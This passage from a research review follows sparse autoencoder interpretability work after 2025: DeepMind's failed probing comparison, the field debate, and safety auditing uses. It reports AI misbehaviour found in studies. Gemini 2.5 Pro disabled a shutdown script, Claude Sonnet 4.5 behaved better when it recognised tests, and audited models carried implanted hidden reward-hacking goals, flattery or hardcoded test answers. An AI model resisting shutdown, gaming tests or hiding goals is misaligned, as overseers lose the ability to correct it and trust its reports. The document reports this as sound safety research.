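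Validation examples expose chance patterns but not spurious correlations, which hold throughout one collection and fail elsewhere. If the harmful prompts in the training data often ended in a bracket, for example, a linear probe could learn to detect brackets. The team assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that SAEs had latents for them. A probe limited to a few latents would then rely only on those concepts. The team later recognised a gap in this argument, since an SAE may have a latent for the bracket too.

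### What the probes scored

The probes worked most reliably at layer 20. Taking the highest value across the prompt's tokens generally gave the best results, though using only the token that ends the user's turn did about as well. The scores below are either AUROCs (the same measure as the AUC used earlier) or differences from the linear probe's score.

| Classifier | Training examples | New examples of the same kind | Out of distribution |
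|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse | Worse | Worse, though close in some cases after fine-tuning |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Worse |
| Linear probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions | 0.00087 lower | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Linear probe on fine-tuned SAEs' reconstructions | 0.0013 lower | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

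With enough latents, the sparse probes did very well on familiar prompts. Contrary to the team's prediction, they lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones, where the linear probe stayed almost perfect. How far they fell short is less clear, because the team calls the out-of-distribution results distinctly worse in one passage but says in another that five or more latents largely close the gap.

The probe on reconstructions shows more directly what the SAEs lost. Applying weights w to a reconstruction gives

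w · x̂ = w · c + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + f_M(w · d_M)

so this probe can draw on every active latent, and sparsity in the probe cannot explain its lower score. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on the real activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand at most. The probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions did so in about five pairs in a hundred. On familiar prompts the difference was tiny. The reconstructions therefore kept enough to tell the training collections apart, but lost some of what carried over to other data.

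The team worried that it had tested SAEs unfairly, because Gemma Scope's chat SAEs had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts and not on the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap between sparse and linear probes. The loss on reconstructions fell by much less, from 0.048 to 0.039. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly concentrated relevant information in fewer latents and recovered only a little of the missing information.

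Training new SAEs on chat data from the start gave no clear further gain. Neither did adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, or giving some latents new random weights before fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues thought their setup might be too noisy to show small differences. Even so, training on the wrong text seems to explain only part of the SAEs' shortfall.

The linear probe also scored so high that an SAE could hardly beat it. The team would still have taken a close score as encouragement for further work if the SAE worked differently from the probe. But a task that a linear probe already solves can reveal a weakness in SAEs much more easily than a strength. The researchers were surprised by how well the probe did, and they recommended such probes for monitoring advanced models with little compute. Nanda later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he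 had become "a big convert to probes".

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the failed prediction and guessed that more than one was correct. The SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even an excellent SAE would not isolate it in a few latents. Or it might be a vague notion that depends on who writes the labels, though a linear probe would then be unlikely to generalise so well.

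### Finding faults in the data

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its dataset. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked at the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts from Alpaca included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. They doubted they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

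The comparison was biased against SAEs because the linear probe was trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean. Without the cleaning, the probe would presumably have relied on the formatting and done worse on unfamiliar prompts, though nobody measured by how much. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that simpler methods can also find such faults in data.

A sparse probe would not have avoided the problem automatically either, because an algorithm that picks the latents with the best separation would have picked the question-mark latent. The advantage came from a person reading the latent's description and seeing that it had nothing to do with harm. The experiment scored only the finished classifiers, so this benefit of SAEs does not appear in its results.

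The same approach can work even if the model that will use the data has no SAE. Because the fault is in the prompts, researchers could look for it with Gemma 2 and its public SAEs before training a classifier for a larger model. The team remarked that SAEs had been useful here mostly for investigating datasets, although the hope had been to use them to investigate models.

### The decision and its reasons

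Google DeepMind's team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work aimed at understanding and improving SAEs, but would keep SAEs in its toolkit. This was a large change, because both of the team's main goals in April 2024 had concerned SAEs. The team speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, since so much investment made most sense if they were going to transform the rest of interpretability. It did not call SAEs useless or tell others to stop working on them.

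The team had the same doubt about transcoders and about crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or several models. It thought none of these methods was likely to be a "gamechanger any time soon". It planned to study how models differ, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that write out their reasoning before answering. It would consider returning to SAEs if their main problems became less severe or it found an important question it could answer with them.

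The probing results alone would not have justified the change, according to the post. Nanda repeated this when people on X questioned the decision, and gave three other reasons:

- Several other attempts at practical tasks had failed, including unlearning and probing under difficult conditions.
- SAEs had many known faults, such as combined concepts, feature absorption and missing features. Latents also often failed to fire on text that matched their descriptions.
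- The few successes seemed niche and contrived, or were about discovering things. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he argued, good uses should not be so hard to find.

These reasons partly overlap, since a missing feature can also cause a failed probe. Nanda helped write some of the negative studies, so they are not entirely independent judgements. But those studies cover several tasks, while the experiment on harmful intent covered one task in one model. He acknowledged that the experiment was the more "emotionally salient" factor and that his team disagreed about how much weight to give it.

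The post also contains an example of the kind of work the team was setting aside. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have some latents that fire on a large share of all tokens and are often hard to interpret. A penalty on L0 does not discourage them, because it depends only on the average firing rate. One latent that fires on 20% of tokens costs as much as twenty that each fire on 1%. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate p:

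penalty = λ × sum over latents of (p + p²/p₀)

If p₀ is 0.1, the sum is 0.6 for the single high-frequency latent and 0.22 for the twenty rare ones. The new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the team had not tested the resulting SAEs on probing or steering, and suspected that training might just have split each uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones. One of the researchers said they would probably have checked further if they had been continuing to work on SAEs.

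The team advised other researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. It suggested investigating why SAEs fail on practical tasks, or looking for ways to train acceptable ones with less compute.

### Whether a perfect SAE would have passed

Nanda said on X that people had hoped SAEs would find things nobody had anticipated, represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely. He thought the first hope was still promising and said his team had tested the other two. Marks, who copied the discussion to LessWrong, disagreed. He thought sparse probes might generalise no better than linear ones even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, a claim about interpretability in general. He had never found the arguments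 for that claim very strong.

A small example supports him. Suppose a model has ten features for ten kinds of harmful request, with directions that all lean partly the same way, and an SAE has learned one latent for each. If the training prompts cover six kinds, a probe with those six latents separates them perfectly from harmless prompts. Now test it on all ten kinds in equal numbers. None of its latents fires on 40% of the harmful prompts, so for those it can only guess, and its AUROC is

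0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

A linear probe can detect every kind by using the component that the ten directions share. The sparse probe fails even though the dictionary is flawless.

This objection does not apply to the result for reconstructions. A perfect SAE would return the original activation, so a probe trained on its reconstructions would do exactly as well as one trained on the activations themselves. The drop of 0.048 is therefore evidence that these particular SAEs lose information the probe uses, but not that all SAEs must. The drop was smaller after fine-tuning, which suggests that at least some of the loss is avoidable.

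Nanda replied to Marks that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should work on tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted slightly worse results than a linear probe's, but he thought the gap meant that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Either harmful intent was not a real concept in the model or the SAEs were bad, and the outcome is the same for someone who needs a detector.

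A reader on LessWrong suggested that the model might have its own concept of harm, slightly different from the one in the labels. An SAE could then describe the model faithfully and still lose to a probe trained on the labels. The reader proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a prompt. The DeepMind experiment could not test this because its labels deliberately ignored refusal. The experiment is good evidence about how to detect a concept that people have already defined and labelled, but weak evidence about how well SAEs describe a model.

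Marks later clarified that he objected only to experiments that use an SAE solely to limit a probe to a few latents. He would consider it fair to let a person read the latents and choose which ones the probe may use, as SHIFT does when it removes latents related to gender. The team had come close to this when it noticed the question-mark latent, but then cleaned the data for both methods. A comparison on the uncleaned data, with a person removing suspicious latents, would have tested the use Marks believed in.

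### What strong baselines imply

Marks also thought that some of Nanda's evidence should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. He argued that when a simple baseline matches an SAE, researchers learn that the task was easier than they had thought, so the SAE's success is weaker evidence for the method. In his view, they also learn that fewer tasks need interpretability than they had assumed.

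How much each lesson applies depends on the baseline. In Anthropic's exercise in finding a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning worked well. That search did not look inside the model, so Marks took its success almost entirely as evidence that interpretability was less necessary. Using a linear probe to discover a spurious correlation is arguably interpretability too, so its success mostly shifts credit from one interpretability method to another. Marks did not count a linear probe as interpretability when it serves only as a classifier. On that view, the results on harmful intent count against interpretability in general.

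His distinction is useful but is a weak defense of SAEs. If fewer tasks need interpretability, there are also fewer on which an SAE can justify the effort of training it. Arthur Conmy, another author of the post, agreed with most of what Marks said and had already become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but he still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

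Rajamanoharan replied on LessWrong that he had come to see SAEs as one unsupervised method among others, similar to clustering. They could give a quick first impression of a model or dataset, but often divided the data in unhelpful ways, and once a researcher had a hypothesis, a method trained on labels would probably do better. He was not sure that SAEs were the best source of hypotheses, since some alternatives need no access to a model's internals and no expensive training beforehand. He largely accepted Marks's two lessons, but expected that simpler methods might become less able to answer questions they can answer today. Nanda was more positive when he looked back in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, calling SAEs "pretty great" for generating hypotheses, though he conceded that probes and steering vectors did better on known concepts.

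Marks agreed with most of this description and said he had already been treating SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering. He conceded that many people had instead hoped for enumerative safety, and that they now had good reason to change their minds. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a rough and incomplete version should be useful already. The DeepMind team had begun its experiment with similar reasoning.

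They still disagreed about where interpretability was most likely to be useful. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He saw more value in cases where researchers know what they are worried about but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model may give the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe. These answers are often the same, so labelled examples may not show which one the model is giving. In *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he argued that researchers can validate an insight by using it to solve a problem, even a toy one, that no one else can solve. His *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* adds that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that are easy to detect from a model's behaviour.

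By those standards, harmful intent was a poor choice of task, because labelled prompts were easy to obtain. It is unclear how common the better-suited tasks are. One commenter doubted that researchers would often be unable to create the data Marks had in mind if they put as much effort into it as into interpretability.

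## Who moved on and who stayed, April 2025 onward

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* what it had decided to do instead of SAE research. It gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and chose problems whose solution would contribute to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. It wanted results within about ten years.

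### DeepMind's account of 2024

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors". It had measured progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and believed it would have moved much faster by testing SAEs on tasks. It also felt that it had learned little in the first six months after "Towards Monosemanticity" about its original question, whether SAEs could give an interpretable description of any activation. SAEs were still its main focus when those six months ended in April 2024.

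Researchers had trained SAEs on frontier models and lowered their reconstruction error, but the team couldn't say what a lower error meant. Zero error would be excellent, though nobody expects to reach it, and there is no rule for translating a drop from 25% to 20% into what an SAE can do.

The team therefore made it a rule to test its work on proxy tasks, which have objective results and stand in for larger goals that researchers can't study directly. For example, researchers who want to find hidden goals in future AI systems can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who haven't been told what it is to find it. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the larger goal. In the team's view, reconstruction error isn't a good proxy because it tracks no clear goal.

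The team also recommended trying prompting, probing and steering before anything more complicated. It still wanted exploratory work, but with a time limit of ideally about two weeks. Researchers should then look for a task that confirms what they have found.

The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team thought it possible but unlikely that the vector itself caused some of this misbehaviour. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In 2024, the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

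Lindsey's team of five works differently, exploring a question freely and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind researchers thought this suited a group with good judgement and early access to new frontier models. One reader objected to DeepMind's whole approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The DeepMind team conceded that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs, but expected that too many researchers already preferred it.

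In some investigations, the team no longer looked inside the model. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

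### Why the same team released Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released a new suite of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

The suite covers five model sizes, each in a base and a chat version. Every layer has transcoders, as well as SAEs at the same three places as in the first suite. The standard dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. Four layers of each model have dictionaries in a wider range of sizes, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents.

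The suite also includes crosscoders that span those four layers and, for the two smallest models, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT latent reads the activation at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It needs a separate direction for each of those outputs, so a CLT for 20 layers has 210 sets of directions, while ordinary transcoders have 20.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, describe several changes that address known faults:

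| Earlier problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Feature absorption | Matryoshka training |
| Latents that fire on a large share of tokens | An extra penalty, which removed all latents firing on more than 10% of tokens |
| Chat SAEs that had not learned from the chat model's replies | Fine-tuning on replies from the Gemma 3 chat models |
| A single random seed for the whole suite | Extra seeds for one combination of size and sparsity in some sets |
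| Training on reconstruction alone | End-to-end fine-tuning of a few SAEs |

They also changed the sparsity penalty so that they could choose a target number of active latents, L:

penalty = λ × (2/L) × (number of active latents − L)²

If L is 50, then 40 and 60 active latents cost the same. The earlier penalty always favored fewer.

McDougall and colleagues evaluated the suite with mostly the same metrics the team had used for the first suite. They left comparisons with simple baselines on downstream tasks as an open problem, as Nanda had in 2024. The team therefore still lacked the kind of evidence about the new SAEs that was most informative by its own December rule, and it is unclear whether they would have done better at detecting harmful intent.

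*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research was now a lower priority, but the team released the suite in the hope that it would be "a useful tool for the community". McDougall and colleagues pointed to a surge of work using SAEs to study model behaviour and circuits, and noted that a full suite costs much more to train than probes or steering vectors. They were more interested in tracing circuits and debugging strange behaviour than in new SAE designs. Google DeepMind also credited the first suite with helping research on hallucinations, secrets that models keep and safer training.

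The release is consistent with the March decision, which had kept SAEs in the team's toolkit. It probably took little of the team's time, since McDougall did most of the project and adapted existing code. But it also keeps newcomers using SAEs. The ARENA course, which had taught SAEs since 2023, planned to switch its exercises from the first Gemma Scope to the new suite.

### Anthropic's transcoders and attribution graphs

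In 2025, Anthropic used CLTs to trace how a model computes an answer. SAEs are awkward for this because an MLP lies between one layer's latents and the next, and its response to one latent depends on everything else in the activation. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sum of latents. If the researcher also holds the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers fixed, the direct effect of latent i on a later latent j at the same token is

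effect = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is the direction it writes, and eⱼ is the direction latent j reads. If fᵢ is 4 and dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, latent i adds 2 to the reading of latent j.

An attribution graph links the latents active on one prompt by these effects and leaves out latents that matter little for the predicted token. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, writing as agarriga, explains that the graphs also contain error nodes for whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. A large error node on an important path is a sign that the dictionary has missed something.

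This work extends the SAE programme. Sharkey's 2024 agenda had already proposed transcoders as the step after SAEs. Anthropic still learned sparse dictionaries, interpreted their latents and had to deal with reconstruction error. DeepMind's team thought its lessons from 2024 probably applied to transcoders and crosscoders too.

Anthropic also continued to use SAEs themselves, and in June 2026 it called them "a valuable tool" for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Its researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model does something worrying and look for important latents, which they may then use as probes on other transcripts or to build attribution graphs. This use is much narrower than the hope of listing every feature in advance, because someone has to notice the behaviour first.

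The same update describes a practical difficulty. A transcript can have thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or single words. Three researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n)/n

For a 500-token turn with 50 active latents per token, an ordinary SAE produces 25,000 activations to read, while a turn-averaged SAE with the same L0 produces 50.

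In one example, an assistant wrongly answers that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which latents gave a complete description of a turn, it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, at 74% against 95%, because ordinary latents often identify specific words. Both tests compare two kinds of SAE, so they don't show whether SAEs help an auditor more than asking a language model to read the transcript.

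### Sharkey's group turns to the weights

Lee Sharkey, who had led the first report on SAEs for language models, moved further from the method. He was still at Apollo Research in January 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveyed the field's unsolved questions. According to a short summary by Garriga-Alonso (agarriga), an outsider who worked at FAR AI, Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of its theoretical beliefs about the nature of concepts in transformers. The group turned to decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations.

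Weight decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of parts:

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_C

The aim is to find parts of the weights, only a few of which the model needs for any one input. Each part does some of the model's computation, whereas a latent describes something present in an activation. If one part handled only the capital of France, removing it should stop the model from answering "Paris" without changing its other answers.

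If the parts add up exactly to the original weights, W, the decomposition leaves no error of the kind that SAEs have. But many sets of parts have the same sum, just as many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, so researchers again rely on sparsity to choose among them. Sharkey's group therefore kept much of his 2024 aim of explaining a network through a few simple parts at a time, but the sparsest parts still might not be the ones the model uses.

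### Goodfire and academic research

Goodfire continued to promote SAEs while working with other methods. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, credits the company with "breakthrough results" on superposition using SAEs and describes its work on DNA models with the Arc Institute. The page is promotional and does not compare SAEs with a simpler method. Goodfire's research posts from early 2026 cover probes for detecting reasoning that a model writes only for show, and using features as training rewards to reduce hallucinations.

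Researchers who had taken different positions on SAEs still collaborated. Nanda, McDougall and Gonçalo Paulo co-authored *The Circuits Research Landscape* with Lindsey, Ameisen and others. Paulo had earlier shown how much SAEs depend on their random seed.

SAE papers continued to appear, including the 2026 studies described earlier, but these examples are not enough to tell whether the number grew. McDougall and colleagues reported a surge, which is some evidence of growth, though they were also justifying a release for the people doing that work. Most of these studies concern language models, and genomics is the clearest example of another field.

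Researchers also had more tools to choose from. In 2026, Neuronpedia listed a circuit tracer, natural language autoencoders and a "Jacobian Lens" alongside its older SAE evaluations.

### Gao's reply and the charge of overcorrection

On 5 December 2025, Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's 2024 SAE paper, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In it, he defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks, which DeepMind's team had given up. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team.

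Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can mislead. A proper debugger shows many wrong assumptions at once, which would matter most when hypotheses such as scheming are hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour alone. He also thought that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail on a different kind of AI.

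Gao disputed that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from the written explanations of its features, then check whether the model still performs well. This is a much stricter test than the usual auto-interpretation score. But he acknowledged that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics, so researchers have to use weaker ones. They then have to judge what partial success on a weaker metric is worth, a problem DeepMind's team also had with reconstruction error.

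Gao's main evidence was OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity, which trains new models from scratch so that their circuits are simple. A 2022 study of a simple behaviour in an existing model had found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, without explaining the MLPs. With the new approach, researchers can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about six channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI built its models to be easier to interpret. Gao accepted this but guessed that researchers could extend the technique to existing models.

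One reader answered that no person could keep all the detail of an AI system in mind, and could not see what was ambitious about "full understanding" if it meant only giving more reliable answers than pragmatic methods do. Another supported Gao, arguing that developers who optimise against an interpretability signal may train models to evade it, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

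Garriga-Alonso commented on a draft of Gao's essay and shares his goal, but he defends SAEs specifically. He thought people were overcorrecting when they told him that SAEs don't work and implied that he should study something else. He thinks that finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to progress towards fully understanding it, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. He admits that they never helped his own research, which used networks small enough to analyse by hand. He suggests letting SAEs use earlier tokens when they choose latents, or training that choice with reinforcement learning. He also thinks SAEs might improve if researchers replaced the assumption that concepts are linear directions.

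Gao also thinks the field should still aim for full understanding, but he gives SAEs a much smaller role in reaching it. He mentions one variant, Jacobian SAEs, among several possible routes and is more interested in sparse circuits.

Garriga-Alonso rightly disputes the conclusion that SAEs are useless, but DeepMind's team never claimed that. His evidence that many latents are interpretable doesn't rebut the team's objection that simpler methods do better on known concepts, and his proposed improvements are untested. The team was open to such work in December, writing that it would welcome even a very complex method that verifiably worked on an important task.

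## Safety uses that kept their value after the reassessment

Google DeepMind's team kept SAEs as a tool mainly because they sometimes reveal things nobody had thought to look for. *Position* makes this a general rule, arguing that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. A concept counts as unknown here if the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Much of the safety work that still uses SAEs seems to fit this rule, though there are competing methods for discovery too.

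### Finding a model's hidden goal

In March 2025, the month of DeepMind's reassessment, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an auditing game. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

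SAEs were among the methods the successful teams used, but they also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Marks himself counts semantic search of that data (searching by meaning) as a good baseline. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents written to implant the goal, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. DeepMind's team thought it very unclear whether this approach would work on a model that had acquired a hidden goal without anyone planting it.

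People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent that could. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

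In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published a much broader test, *AuditBench*. They implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and combined each way with two kinds of training against confessing, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses.

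The agent could always chat with the model. For the SAE tool, the researchers ran the model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 strongest latents at each token. They then discarded tokens where the latents had no common theme.

With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tools used another language model to write many varied inputs, ran the audited model on all of them and returned the results. One of these, which had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

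SAEs did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools.

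The agent also failed to use some good leads. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE tool returned a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more skilled investigator might have made more progress with the same latents. The tool's design also limited what it could find, because 50 generic prompts may not trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

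These results are less favorable to SAEs than those from the hidden-goal game, and the models' training may partly explain why. Marks and colleagues had used synthetic documents to implant the hidden goal. In *AuditBench*, the five tools that used the models' internals helped on average only with models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. For those models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, though little of that gain came from SAEs. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. The hidden-goal game, which tested only one model, was therefore weak evidence that SAEs would help with audits in general.

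### Explaining behaviour from the inside

An auditor can often find out what a model does by talking to it, but explaining why it behaves that way is harder, because several internal causes can produce the same text.

A good example is the set of latents that Ferrando and Obeso found for known and unknown names, which could make the model answer or decline a question. DeepMind's team said there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with a model saying "I don't know", but found this result interesting because the search had made no reference to refusing. This suggests that the model uses a name's familiarity to decide whether to answer.

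It is a weaker example of discovering something unknown, because the researchers had already sorted the names into known and unknown and could have built an ordinary steering vector from the two groups. The link to refusal was the surprise, but that vector might have revealed it too.

OpenAI used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared latents before and after fine-tuning and found several that represented misaligned personas. A latent for a toxic persona controlled the behaviour most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would be misaligned. A person could also notice the misalignment by reading the model's answers, but the latents provided a possible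 explanation for it. Narrow training may have had such broad effects because it strengthened a character the model could already imitate.

The case for discovery is strongest in Anthropic's 2025 work with attribution graphs. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Right after the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active. The model had apparently chosen the rhyme before writing the second line rather than on reaching its end, and the researchers supported this by intervening on the model's activations.

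The finding depends on how specific the latent is. As *Position* points out, a latent that fired on all animals would have left it unclear whether the model was planning a rhyme. A linear probe could also have tested for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, but someone would first have had to suspect the plan and guess the word. Reading the couplet would not have shown whether the model had planned it, since a model that improvised could have written the same one.

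The same study examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One latent represented a sum of roughly 40 and roughly 50, another represented a final digit of 5, and the two together give 95. Few people would have thought to train a probe for either. These results came from cross-layer transcoders, so they support dictionary learning more than SAEs specifically.

### Reviewing Claude before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to include evidence from mechanistic interpretability. The researchers used this evidence to examine the model's tendency to recognise Anthropic's alignment tests and behave better on them.

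SAEs supplied part of the evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can recognize when it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", fired more often as post-training went on. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that such representations were active on emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

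The model also sometimes said it was being tested, so the researchers could suspect the problem without an SAE. The latents gave them evidence about when the model recognized a test without saying so, and about when in training that recognition had grown.

However, SAE latents were no better at changing the model's behaviour than the steering vector from one pair of contrasting prompts. By then the researchers knew which concept they wanted to suppress, so they could write two prompts that differed in it. An SAE may divide such a broad concept among many latents and lose some of it in the reconstruction error. That would explain why the simpler steering vector did at least as well, though nobody has shown that this was the reason.

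Steering also had an advantage over writing better tests, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect text written by a language model, which ruled out most easy ways of making tests look real. DeepMind's team could not think of a method it expected to work better than steering here.

Anthropic was still using SAEs in its reviews in 2026. *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system for checking transcripts from the model's post-training. Researchers chose latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The system regularly sampled transcripts and flagged some of them. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, reports that the SAE was trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to find the latents that mattered to the model's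 behaviour, much as Templeton and colleagues had in 2024. The latents Anthropic found included ones for "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

Someone had to name the concepts for this monitoring in advance, so a linear probe for each could also detect them. An SAE removes the need to collect labelled examples of every concept, which would be especially hard for something like distress. But a latent for deception can miss some kinds of deception, and the system would then miss transcripts that contain only those kinds. It is therefore better suited to finding transcripts worth reading than to showing that a training run was free of deception.

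### Finding patterns in text

Researchers can also use SAEs to study a collection of text instead of the model that reads it. *Position* describes a method for this by Movva and colleagues (2025). It can be used to find out what makes people click on news headlines, given thousands of headlines and the number of clicks each received. The researchers turn each headline into a vector with a language model and train an SAE on the vectors. They then select the latents that best predict the number of clicks and have a language model describe each one. Each description serves as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest get more clicks.

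This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than direct prompting of a language model, topic models, counts of short phrases, or the same vectors without an SAE. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Movva co-wrote both the original study and *Position*, so this is not an independent assessment, but the comparison included several serious alternatives.

Errors in the latents matter less here than in a classifier, because once a researcher has the hypothesis about protest, they can test it by labeling the headlines directly, without using the latent again. This catches false hypotheses but does not reveal ones the SAE missed.

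Movva and colleagues also applied SAEs to the human preference data that companies use to train chatbots. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. A company could check for such patterns before training a model on the data. DeepMind used SAEs in a similar way when it found the question marks in its own dataset.

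SAEs can also help compare two models by their answers. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run the answers through a separate model with an SAE and look for latents that fire more often on one model's text. Their baseline is a language model that lists and summarises the differences.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved this kind of baseline and ran a closer comparison. Both methods saw the answers of two models to 1,000 real user prompts and produced hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more". The researchers then tested each hypothesis on 500 other prompts, using a language model as judge:

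frequency = pairs of answers to which the hypothesis applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs for which it names the right model / pairs to which it applies

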